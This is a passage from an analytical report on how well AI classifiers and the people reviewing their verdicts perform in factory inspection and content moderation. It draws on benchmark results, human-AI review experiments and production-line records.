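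Some inspection systems learn from labelled defects instead. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained an image classifier to sort photographs of steel into six types of defect. A language model writes the inspection report but does not influence the decision. The classifier named the right defect in 268 of 270 test images, or 99.3%. When the researchers added random combinations of blur, brightness changes and visual noise, accuracy fell to 87.8% at the mildest setting, 38.5% at the next and 33.7% at the strongest.

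Their system sends an image to a person if the classifier's confidence is below 90% or its top two answers are within 10 percentage points of each other. This rule sent 237 of the 270 undamaged images to a person, including both that the classifier got wrong. The classifier was right about the other 33, but with so few cases, its true accuracy on such images could be as low as 89%.

The rule sent so many images to people because the classifier was underconfident. Its confidence was between 60% and 90% on 223 images, and it was right on all of them. A 60% threshold would have sent only 14 images to people and still caught both errors, although nobody could have known that before the test. The confidence results come only from the undamaged images, so they don't show whether the rule would catch errors caused by blur and noise. Because the dataset has no images of good steel, the test can't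 measure false alarms or misses.

General-purpose models that can watch video are another option. *MMVIAD* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two-second computer-generated clips in which the camera moves about 120 degrees around an object, since some cracks are visible only from certain angles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly classified the object as defective or not in 69.3% of clips. Experts scored 91.2% on a sample of the clips, and people without inspection experience scored 87.3%.

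Even 69.3% may overstate the model's ability. About 65% of the clips in the whole dataset show a defect, so if the test clips have the same mix, a model could score about 65% by calling every object defective. Three versions of the open model Qwen3-VL scored between 33.9% and 35.1%, about what they would get by calling every object good.

Zhao and colleagues trained the largest of these Qwen models on similar clips of 36 types of object and tested it on 12 new types. The training raised its accuracy at detecting defects from 39.5% to 60.7%, which is still below Gemini's 69.1% on the same objects.

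### Which errors moderation models make

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The items include user prompts, dialogue and statements about social groups. Each model had to decide whether to flag each item and state its confidence. The table shows the results for six general-purpose models that anyone can download. The last column gives each model's error rate on the half of the items where its stated confidence was highest.

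| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Error, all items | Error, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged most of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful ones, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. A platform that compared only overall error would not know whether a model was more likely to anger users by flagging harmless posts or to leave abuse up.

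Hu also ran two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models for reference. The newer one, gpt-5.4-mini, had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and missed 19.4% of the harmful items. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but they missed between 11% and 50% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed the most, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

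Some of these tendencies depend on the wording of the question. Hu asked the models to answer A to flag an item and B to pass it, then swapped the letters. On one of the seven benchmarks, this changed OLMo's false-alarm rate from 3% to 73% and its miss rate from 80% to 2%. The swap reversed the main type of error in four of the twelve model-benchmark pairs Hu tried, so a platform needs to test a model with the exact prompt it plans to use.

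### Why better calibration may not change who reviews what

A model's confidence should be well calibrated, and it should also be lower on the items the model gets wrong, which helps a platform choose what to defer to people. Neither property guarantees the other. All six models were overconfident. OLMo was the best calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked, but when the least confident half of its items went to people, its error on the rest was 24.7%, down only from 32.2%. The same deferral reduced Qwen2.5-32B's error from 13.6% to 4.4%.

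Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It converts a model's probability p that a post is harmful to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides the result by a number T, the temperature, and converts it back to a probability. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled items.

For Gemma, the best T was about 6.2. A post with a 99.8% probability of being harmful then drops to 73%, and one at 95% drops to 62%. The first post still has the higher probability, and the model still flags both because they remain above 50%. Posts below 50% move up towards it but never cross it. The order of posts from least to most confident therefore stays the same, so a platform that defers the least confident half will defer the same posts as before.

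Scaling changes which posts are deferred if the platform uses a fixed cutoff. If the platform defers every post with confidence below 90%, neither of the two example posts would go to a reviewer before scaling, but both would afterwards. The platform could have deferred the same posts by raising its cutoff on the original scores. Scaling lets the platform treat the cutoff as a probability, which the earlier cost calculations require, but it doesn't make the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

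In Hu's tests, scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But the scaling was fitted on a test in which half the items were harmful, so the probabilities would still need Elkan's correction for prevalence on a platform where harmful posts are rare.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

To choose better cases for review, a platform can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, asked language models to answer each moderation question with one of four numbers, meaning no, yes, not enough evidence, or a policy too unclear to apply. Their escalation model then used several signals:

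- the probabilities of the possible answers, including how far the top one was ahead of the next
- the confidence that the language model reported in words or numbers
- whether it had chosen either of the two inconclusive answers

The escalation model is a weighted sum of these signals, fitted to past cases where the researchers knew whether the language model had been right. On a set of English texts, it raised the AUROC for predicting gpt-4o-mini's errors from 83.6% with the best single signal to 93.5%. For gpt-4o, the AUROC rose only from 90.5% to 90.6%.

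The paper also reports that, with gpt-4o-mini, using the new model cost $38, compared with $127 for never escalating and $132 for escalating by the best single signal. It estimates the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave, and sets the cost of a review at about 64% of that.

The $38 is too low to be the total cost. Trusting all the answers led to 150 errors and cost $127, so each error cost about $0.85 and each review about $0.54. The new model sent 148 items for review, which alone would cost $80. The problem is in the paper's cost function, which adds up

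(cost of an error × errors trusted) + (cost of a review × items reviewed) − (cost of an error × errors caught).

An error that a reviewer catches has already dropped out of the first term, so subtracting it again counts the benefit twice.

Without the last term, the new model costs about $120 and the best single signal about $220. These figures are approximate because they are derived from rounded results. The new model is still far better than the single signal, but it saves only a few dollars compared with no review. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed items are errors. About 100 of the 148 reviewed items, or 68%, were errors. A platform that counted the harm to users would probably put a higher cost on errors, and review would then save more.

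The results on video were weaker. Even by the paper's own cost function, three open models gained nothing over the best simple measure. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, escalation cost $47, while trusting every answer cost $42.

### Posts with no agreed right answer

All these scores are calculated as if each label were correct. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied how often moderators overrule one another on Reddit, where volunteers do most of the moderation in discussion communities. They collected 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, made before December 2022 in 24 communities, most of them political. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item.

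The paper's statement that one case in seven was disputed is based on a figure of 13.5%, which is a share of actions, not cases. A disputed case involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were disputed. Real disagreement may be more common, because a dispute is recorded only if a second moderator acts. But many of the recorded disputes look like simple corrections. In one, an automated filter meant for transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the letters "tren".

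Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, and treated the last action in each case as the right answer. Each model saw the comment and the community's description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, averaged an F1 of 0.61 across approvals and removals for undisputed human decisions, and 0.51 where humans had disagreed with one another. Guessing would give about 0.50. The task was difficult partly because moderators often acted on a whole conversation, while the models saw only one comment.

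Accuracy is a less reliable measure of how well a classifier applies the rules when moderators disagree about the correct labels. Suppose qualified moderators would split evenly on 100 of 1,000 test posts, and each of those posts is labeled with the decision of whichever moderator acted last. A classifier that gets all 900 clear posts right should match about 50 of the other labels, for an accuracy of about 95%. A second classifier that scores 97% may be no better at applying the rules. It may have learned the labelers' habits or matched more of their labels by chance.

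Labels can also be clearly questionable. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten human-labelled datasets, in which one item marked unsafe was "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard both classified it as safe, and the test counted this as a miss for each. The models' scores varied more between tests than between the two models. Their average F1 was 0.77 and 0.74, respectively, on this collection, but about 0.92 on a set of artificially generated examples.

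### From a test set to a live system

Most of these benchmarks contain a far higher share of bad items than a factory or platform would see. In Hu's test, the other OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, had a false-alarm rate of 5.7% and missed 24.9% of harmful items, so 93% of its flags were right. On the platform from the previous section, where 0.5% of 100 million daily posts break the rules, the same error rates would produce about 5.7 million false alarms a day, and only 6% of flags would be right. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because some of the harmless test items are deliberately tricky, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much lower.

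Prevalence can also change which model ranks best. Hu compares the six general-purpose models by expected cost and finds that OLMo has the lowest when at most 5% of content is harmful. But if false alarms and misses are weighted equally, a system that never flags anything would have an even lower expected cost. At 5% prevalence, it would misjudge 5% of posts, while OLMo would misjudge 12%.

A fixed test also doesn't measure how well a classifier works when users adapt to it. Hu's benchmark includes prompts written to get past safety systems, but they aren't revised after the classifier catches them, as a user's post can be. If a classifier misses 8.7% of harmful posts and each rewrite has the same independent chance of getting through, a user who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learns from each removal would probably do better. The test items also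 stay the same while slang and events change.

The tests also don't measure how accurate the reviewers are. Hu measures the error only on the posts that remain automated, and Bachar and colleagues assume that a reviewer corrects every error. In Hu's results, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong about 23% of the half of the posts it was less confident about. Sending those posts to people reduces the overall error only if the reviewers are wrong about fewer than 23% of them, and people may find many of them hard too.

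## Experiments with people who check a machine's decisions

Researchers measure how well people check a classifier's decisions by showing them items along with the classifier's verdicts. The researchers already know the correct answers, and they compare groups who see different amounts of information. Most of the relevant experiments involve factory inspection, baggage screening or medical images, and few involve content moderators.

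### Factory workers with a score and a heatmap

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who had nearly 14 years of experience on average. Each worker judged the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and had about ten seconds per image.

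An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap, which highlighted the parts of the image that looked least like a good board.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. The last two columns of the table show the reported percentages as numbers of boards.

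| | Balanced accuracy | Defects caught | Defects missed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | About 5 | About 8 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | About 2 | About 1 |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. The AI was wrong about five boards, and these workers corrected 86.4% of its mistakes, or about four. But they also overruled 6.5% of its correct verdicts, which added about 13 new mistakes. They trusted the machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. On average, they dismissed at least three of the 26 defects it had flagged, or 12%, slightly more than the 10% assumed for the operator in the earlier calculations.

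Workers with the heatmap overruled only 1.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and corrected 96.9% of the wrong ones. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone. Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap let workers compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge. It may also have helped by showing them where to look, since a board has many components and both groups spent only about five seconds on each image. Testing a third group with a plain marker around the suspicious spot could have distinguished between the two explanations.

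The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the score made the workers perform worse than they would have unaided. It shows only that they would have done better by following the score every time.

Whether it is worth paying a worker to review boards with the heatmap depends on the costs of mistakes and reviews. Workers with the heatmap caught almost as many defects as the AI, and nearly all of their advantage came from rejecting about two fewer good boards. With the illustrative costs used earlier (1 for a good board scrapped, 50 for an escaped defect and 0.2 for a review), the AI's mistakes cost 103 and the workers' cost about 99. Reviewing all 200 boards would therefore save about 4 in mistakes but cost 40.

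The test boards were also defective far more often than boards on most lines, at 14%. About nine in ten of the AI's flags were right, whereas about 99% were wrong on the Siemens line described in the first section. Workers may learn to rely on a heatmap that usually points to a real defect, and to ignore one that usually points to a harmless smudge.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with and without it caught 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms.

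The radiologists with the heatmap agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but they overruled only 50.8% of its mistakes, compared with 57.7% for radiologists without it. The difference in overruled mistakes could be due to chance, because the AI was wrong about only five images. A heatmap seemed to help the factory workers notice the AI's errors, but this result gives no sign that it helped the radiologists do so.

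### Inspecting after a robot

People can also become less careful when they know that something else has already checked an item. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this happens when the partner is a robot.

In one experiment, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board a student examined. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects with red squares. The students had watched the arm move from board to board as if taking pictures, but the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were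 perfect for the first 240 boards but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, a miss rate of 15%. Those who inspected boards after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of the board surface, spent the same amount of time searching, and rated their own effort similarly high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without noticing them. The experiment didn't measure attention directly, so this is an interpretation.

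If this is right, a supervisor can't detect the problem by watching how long an operator spends on each board or where the operator looks. A rule requiring reviewers to keep a post open for a minimum time would have the same weakness.

The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants were also students who had never inspected circuit boards professionally.

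Cymek and colleagues describe earlier studies with mixed results. In one, two people checked chemical products in turn. The second person checked less often and missed more after learning that the first made almost no mistakes. In another, people filled gift bags alone, with a human partner or with a robot. Those who worked with the robot reported slightly less effort but filled just as many bags.

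The robot still helped overall. In the last 80 images, it marked 19 of the 24 defects and the students found 3.3 more, making about 22, assuming they left its correct marks in place. Students working alone typically found about 19. But if working with the robot hadn't affected the students' own search, the total would have been about 23. The earlier calculations showed that two checks can miss the same defects because they are hard to see. Here the five defects the robot missed were the same for both groups, and the robot's good record seems to have made people worse at finding them.

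A factory that tests its operators without the machine may therefore underestimate how much they miss when they work with it on the line. The same may apply to a platform that tests its reviewers on posts without showing them the classifier's verdict.

### Real defects among many false suggestions

Cymek and colleagues studied defects that the machine failed to mark, while *Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids* (Selmaier, Kunz and colleagues, 2022) looked at what happens when the machine marks too much. A scatter grid filters out stray radiation in an X-ray machine, and flaws in it can show up in patients' images. To inspect a grid, a tester searches a test image of about 4,200 by 3,500 pixels for defects that may be only two to eight pixels across.

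Seven trained testers assessed ten images with and without the AI. Unaided, they found 20 critical defects. With the AI, they looked only at the areas it highlighted and confirmed or rejected each one. It highlighted 214 areas, including all 20 defects they had found unaided. They rejected 197 and confirmed 17.

Six of the areas the testers rejected contained defects they had called critical in the unaided inspection. Three of the defects they confirmed were new. The testers therefore found 17 defects when they checked only the AI's suggestions, compared with 20 unaided, even though the AI had highlighted all 20 of those. Most factory verification stations also show the operator only what the machine has flagged.

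Selmaier and colleagues suggest that reviewing so many areas caused decision fatigue, but they didn't measure fatigue. No independent test established which defects were critical, so the testers may instead have changed their minds about borderline ones. The study is also very small. Even if the 20 defects were independent, the true share that testers would reject in this way could be from about 12% to 54%.

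The two inspections together found 23 defects. Selmaier and colleagues call this an improvement of 13.4%, although an increase from 20 to 23 is 15%. A second unaided inspection might also have found some of the extra three, but the study did not test this.

### Why people miss rare defects

In normal inspection work, most of the items a person checks are fine. Psychologists have found that this makes people more likely to miss the few that aren't, which they call the low-prevalence effect. The best-known early experiments, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, used simulated baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in these experiments missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

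Part of the reason is that people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare. People also demand more evidence before they report a target. If an inspector has seen 200 harmless marks in a row, the next faint line has to look more like a crack before the inspector rejects the board.

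*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguishes sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from harmless items) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before they say a target is present). When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but sensitivity showed no reliable change. A stricter criterion leads to more misses and usually fewer false alarms.

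Experience doesn't seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. But they could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weaker results were never published.

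Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but the researchers spread them out enough to keep cancer rare overall. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session in which half the cases were cancer. The miss rate had been much higher in normal work. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy.

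For an operator who sees only flagged boards, the prevalence of defects equals the machine's precision, which fell from 4.7% to 0.5% in the earlier example when the factory improved its soldering. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the operator would miss a larger share of the remaining defects. Lowering the machine's false-alarm rate would raise precision, so it could help the operator catch more defects as well as save time. No experiment described here tested this on a production line, and most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, with few below 1%.

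On the example platform, nearly half of the flagged posts break the rules, so the effect should be weak for people who review flags. It should be much stronger for people who audit random samples of unflagged posts, because only about one in 2,000 of those posts breaks the rules. If auditors missed many of these violations, the classifier's recall would look better than it is.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Operators and moderators seldom learn the correct answer after each decision, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how many targets they miss at work.

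### Whether a person improves on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, as inspection and moderation do. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

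*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports much more favourable results, with positive findings in 76 of the 87 studies that compared people alone with people using AI. The two reviews are compatible because they use different baselines. If people alone are 80% accurate, AI alone is 95% and the two together are 90%, the combination would count as an improvement over people alone in the healthcare review and as a loss relative to AI alone in the meta-analysis.

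The workers at Siemens who saw only a score fit the pattern in the meta-analysis, while those who also saw a heatmap slightly beat the AI. A factory choosing between full automation and human review needs to know how workers using the AI compare with the AI alone, but one adding AI to an existing team needs a comparison with its current inspectors working without AI, which the Siemens experiment didn't include.

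*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that included that second comparison. Thirty certified airport screeners and 30 students were tested on 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group could turn on an aid that warned of a possible weapon and, if they wished, drew a frame around it. The aid warned about every bag with a weapon, but it sometimes gave a false alarm or framed the wrong object.

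The main measure was d′, which describes how well a person distinguishes bags with weapons from bags without, regardless of how readily that person rejects a bag. With the aid, the students' average rose from 1.15 to 1.49, still far below the screeners' average, which barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.33. The evidence that the aid helped students more than screeners was borderline (p = 0.06).

The screeners' behaviour changed with the aid, although their d′ stayed stable. The reported averages imply that their detection rate for weapons rose from about 76% without the aid to 84% with it, while their false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 9%. This change is useful if a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary bag search, even though the screeners were no better at distinguishing bags with weapons from bags without them.

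The screeners also followed the aid's advice more often than the students did. They confirmed 76% of its warnings and accepted 96% of its all-clear messages, compared with 58% and 88% for students. Because the aid never missed a weapon, accepting an all-clear was always right, so the experiment can't show what these screeners would have done if the aid had missed one. That type of error caused trouble for the students who followed the robot.

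### Experiments with moderators

Researchers have run fewer experiments of this kind with content moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) noted that little research with real moderators had been published, and tested whether explaining why a post might be hateful helped working moderators decide faster. General explanations made no difference to their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%.

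On the example platform with 1,130 reviewers, a saving of that size would free about 80 people. But an explanation may speed up reviewers either by helping them understand the post more quickly or by leading them to accept the classifier's decision with less thought. To find out which, a platform would have to include posts that the classifier had got wrong and check how often reviewers overruled it.

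Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people write rules about when to trust a classifier instead of reviewing posts one at a time. A person might decide, for example, to rely on its decisions for comments that contain certain words. The researchers ran a randomised experiment with comments similar to the classifier's training data and comments from a different source, and concluded that this approach showed promise for improving the classifier's performance. It also suits the scale of moderation, because one rule can cover thousands of posts.

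The approach doesn't remove human error, and a mistake in a rule affects every post the rule applies to, instead of just one. The platform would still need to check samples of the posts each rule covers, especially when slang changes.

The results of the factory experiments may not carry over to moderation, partly because reviewers often have to interpret a rule. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When one category became rare and people received no feedback, they started to include items in it that they would previously have left out. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. If it also happens in moderation, reviewers who see fewer openly hateful posts might begin to treat milder ones as hateful. However, the experiments Caruso and colleagues describe used other kinds of material, and the change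 was weak when people classified images of skin lesions.

### Attempts to reduce the errors

Many remedies have failed to fix the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Filming people while they searched improved their overall detection, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Showing the image in two parts, one after the other, didn't reduce the effect, and making people wait before answering didn't eliminate it. Having two people search the same image gave mixed results. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help.

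Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item in each image that looked most like the target, even when no target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. Other researchers then added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was a target, and the effect came back in that step. An operator at a verification station has a job much like that second step.

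Rewards and misleading feedback can also make people report more targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when targets carried different rewards than when the rewards were equal, although prevalence affected performance more than reward did. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who gave such feedback would be deceiving its staff and would probably get more false alarms.

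The most promising remedy is to mix known defects into the work. Airports already add images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues tested whether this practice also improves detection. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. One image in ten contained a T. Adding 50 images with known targets to 250 normal ones, and showing students the correct answer after each added image, improved detection of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

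The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers added. In a second experiment, people searched for both T and O. When all the added targets were of one letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment, where 80% of the added targets were of one letter, may explain this. People looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequent letter, and they examined no more shapes in total than before. A factory that seeds its queue with items that have missing components might therefore catch more of those defects without catching more cracked joints. Seeding would help least with new kinds of defect or new slang, because nobody knows yet what to seed.

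Seeding on this scale also takes time. The 50 added images raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. At a verification station where 1% of flags are real defects, reaching 25% would require 32 seeded defects for every 100 normal flags, or about a third more work. Seeding at a lower rate can still measure how often operators miss targets, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, but it might not make them miss fewer.

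Earlier results were less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the methods Wolfe tried for reducing the effect, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and these bursts also raised false alarms. According to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting such test cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people check each case.

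Another proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's verdict. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the first judgement, the AI's result and the final decision. The record would show how often the AI led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. The review also warns that a plausible heatmap doesn't stop people from relying too much on the AI.

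There is little direct evidence that a blind first judgement improves accuracy. In one experiment that the thyroid review describes, 20 operators each scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The robot experiment gives some indirect support, since students who saw no marks found more of the defects the robot had missed. In the X-ray grid test, the testers found six critical defects when working unaided that they rejected when they reviewed the AI's suggestions.

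Judging blind adds more work in a factory than on a platform. An inspector who doesn't know where the machine found a fault has to search the whole board, which takes up most of the time automation saved. A moderator usually has to read the whole post anyway, so hiding the classifier's score adds little work. But if the queue contains only flagged posts, the moderator still knows that the classifier flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged posts would make the judgement closer to blind.

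Rotating people between inspection and other work is a common suggestion for keeping them alert, but none of the experiments described here tested it. In the robot experiment, every student took a break of at least one minute after each set of 80 images, and those who followed the robot still missed more in the last set. The researchers didn't compare different breaks or working times, so there is little evidence here on whether longer breaks or a change of task would help.

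## Records from factory inspection lines

In the experiments above, researchers knew in advance which items were defective. Nobody knows this on a working production line, so a factory's records mostly cover what its machines flagged and what its operators then decided. A missed defect enters the records only if someone finds it later. Most published success rates also come from companies that built or sell the systems, and these companies usually describe time saved in more detail than defects missed.

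### How much unaided inspectors miss

Articles about automated inspection often say that human inspectors catch about 80% of defects. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) reports a similar estimate from an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops components for American nuclear weapons.

The figure probably goes back to much older research. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) cites a 1975 publication for error rates of 20% to 30% in most inspection tasks. These errors can include rejecting good items, although the paper says misses are much more common. Rates vary widely between tasks. In very simple accept-or-reject work, inspectors may get one item in 1,000 wrong. In liquid penetrant testing, where a liquid seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible, they find around half of the defects.

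In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See reports on the Sandia experiment mentioned in the first section. The 82 inspectors, from American nuclear weapons sites, caught 85% of defects but also rejected 35% of the good parts. Suppose that good and defective parts form two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier benchmark example. If inspectors with the same ability to tell them apart had rejected 5% of good parts, they would have caught only about 40% of the defective ones.

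An early presentation of the experiment, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), describes the parts as small foil tabs that could have defects such as tears, fingerprints and folds. Some folds were acceptable if small enough. The inspectors had at least a year's experience and practised until they reached 90% accuracy, then took about a minute per tab. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others, so a factory whose most common defect is hard to detect can't rely on the 85% average.

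The experiment also tested a form of deferral, in which a second inspector re-examined tabs that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Preliminary results suggested this might help, but in the final analysis See found it neither effective nor efficient.

### False alarms on circuit board lines

Siemens' *When automated processes actually slow down production*, which promotes software for reducing false alarms, says that up to 95% of alarms from circuit board inspection machines are false. A public record from one of the company's own production lines shows a higher share.

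Pfab and colleagues recorded a Siemens line for 132 days. The machine flagged an average of 3,300 solder spots a day, and operators confirmed about 35 of them as defects, so about 99% of flags were wrong. Operators confirmed one flag in 37 under one of the line's five inspection configurations and one in 305 under another. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this work, operators would be more likely to miss an equally clear defect under the second configuration.

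This line may not be typical, since a factory with few false alarms has less reason to collect and release such data. According to Pfab and Rothering, a missed defect does much more harm than an unnecessary manual check. Factories therefore have a reason to set the machines cautiously, so the high share of false alarms doesn't mean that the machines are faulty.

Siemens also states, without giving a source, that an operator has a 30% chance of missing a real error, which is the top of the range from 1975. In the heatmap experiment, the Siemens workers who saw only a score dismissed about 12% of the defects the AI had flagged. The board records can't show how often operators miss real errors, because a single operator judged each flag on the Siemens line, and on the line that Rao and colleagues studied, a second operator rechecked only the flags that the first had upheld.

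### What a second classifier removes

The software that Siemens promotes addresses the problem by adding a second classifier between the machine and the operator. Pfab and Rothering tested this idea on the 132-day recording. The targets were to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and lose at most 1% of the real defects.

They developed their models on the first half of the recording. As is common, they randomly assigned 80% of these flags to training and 20% to testing. Two models met both targets on average over ten runs, although some individual runs failed. Both were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One gave extra weight to the rare real defects by balancing the training data.

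Pfab and Rothering then applied the two models to the second half of the recording, in five consecutive blocks of about 44,000 flags. The table gives the range across the blocks.

| | Target | Balanced random forest | Ordinary random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms removed | At least 40% | 41.5–78% | 39.7–76% |
| Real defects lost | At most 1% | 5.3–9.4% | 10.2–15% |

Both models missed far too many defects from the first block onwards. The random split had hidden the problem because the data changed over time. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the measurements, they found groups of similar flags that appeared only during certain periods. A random test set contains flags from the same periods as the training data, but a model on a real line has to classify flags from periods outside its training data.

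Nobody knows exactly what changed. Pfab and colleagues suggest that someone may have modified the inspection program without telling them, and note that small outside factors can affect electronics production.

Averaged over the five blocks, both models removed about 60% of the false alarms, but the balanced model lost 8% of the defects and the other lost 12%. If real defects were as common in these blocks as in the whole recording, the balanced model saved about 700 manual checks for each defect it lost, or about two hours of work at the ten seconds per check assumed earlier. It would therefore save money only if a lost defect cost less than two hours of an operator's time. Meeting the original targets would have saved about 3,800 checks, or more than ten hours, per lost defect.

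A factory using such a model might not notice that defects were getting through. To measure how many, it needs to know which cleared boards were defective, but the model is meant to spare operators from checking those boards. Pfab and Rothering suggest having people check a random sample of them.

Pfab and Rothering also reviewed 12 earlier studies of machine learning in circuit board production. None had released its data or code, and 11 had not examined whether the data changed over time. Some judged their models mainly by accuracy, which can be badly misleading when real defects are rare. In Pfab and Rothering's own test, a dummy model that dismissed every flag was 99.2% accurate but missed every defect.

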